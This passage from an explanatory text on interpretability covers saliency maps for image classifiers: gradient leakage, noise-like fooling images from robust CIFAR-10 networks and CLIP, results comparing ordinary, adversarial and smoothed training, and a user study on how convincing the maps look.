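After the same attack, $x_3$ is 0.65 and contributes 0.15, while the other inputs are −0.35 and contribute nothing, so the classifier is still right. The gradient of $f_r$ at the original picture is 1 for $x_3$ and 0 for every other input, so the change that makes the classifier robust also removes the leakage.

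The leaked part of the map accurately measures sensitivity, because raising $x_1$ in this picture would raise $f$. In BlockMNIST, adding a faint stroke of a digit to the patch gives a picture unlike any in the dataset, so sensitivity to the stroke is off-manifold. But the same stroke is real evidence in pictures that have the digit in that position, so this sensitivity is not just left over from the network's random starting weights. Some of what looks like noise in a standard map may therefore show where the network would respond to evidence, even though this picture has none there.

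### Robust networks and fooling images

A network can have clear gradients near photographs and still be confidently wrong elsewhere. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. For each class, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident in that class. They then estimated how many directions the resulting images varied in, using the participation ratio, which gives less weight to directions with less variance. The ratio was about 10 for photographs of one class, about 3,060 for a standard network's images (the maximum is 3,072), and still about 250 for the most robust networks' images.

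Most of the images looked like noise, even for robust networks. Among the networks with sample pictures, the one with the highest robust accuracy, 71.07%, produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, while one with 43.21% produced nothing recognisable. The 90% threshold may be hard for robust networks to reach, since they are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly. Even so, adversarial training only covers small changes to training photographs, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent fooling images that begin as noise.

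Salvatore and colleagues found the same problem in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Images optimised to match "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise and varied in about as many directions as images optimised for a meaningless string of letters.

### Clearer maps of less accurate networks

A robust network's saliency maps may not explain a standard network, because the two networks may rely on different evidence. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* shows how much the two can differ. It compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added block that smooths the feature maps after an early layer. The block blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. The table gives the results in that order for plain gradient maps. ImageNette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

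| Measure | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 89.9% → 79.9% → 80.3% | 90.9% → 80.5% → 80.8% | 96.3% → 70.8% → 66.6% |
| Accuracy under attack | 9.5% → 67.7% → 66.8% | 4.8% → 54.3% → 53.9% | 1.6% → 12.2% → 13.5% |
| Concentration of the map (Gini index) | 0.54 → 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.49 → 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Instability relative to the output | 11.03 → 13.12 → 11.77 | 2.33 → 2.55 → 2.54 | 2.74 → 2.88 → 2.77 |

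On ImageNette, the standard network must have been right and the adversarially trained (robust) network wrong on at least 25.5% of the test pictures. For those pictures, the robust network's map explains a different answer from the standard network's. If someone uses the robust network to classify pictures, its map describes the network in use, but the classifications are considerably less accurate.

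The Gini index is 0 when a map is evenly spread and approaches 1 when a few pixels dominate. Adversarial training clearly raised it on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNette, where the permitted change was only 1/255. Adversarial training also increased instability, which compares changes in the map with changes in the class scores, on all three datasets. Smoothing reversed most of this increase on Fashion MNIST and ImageNette, but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. On ROAD, the variant of Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, the faithfulness score of plain gradient maps hardly changed on Fashion MNIST, rose slightly on CIFAR-10, and rose from 0.13 to 0.19 on ImageNette, entirely because of smoothing. For integrated gradients, smoothing lowered the score on Fashion MNIST and ImageNette compared with adversarial training alone.

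In the same paper, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps for 20 pictures from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, without being told which network each map came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for standard networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with smoothing. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When participants saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's map and 15% chose the standard network's.

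The ratings measure how convincing the maps looked, because the study did not ask participants to predict what a network would do with another picture. Participants trusted the robust networks' classifications more than the standard networks', although the robust networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures.
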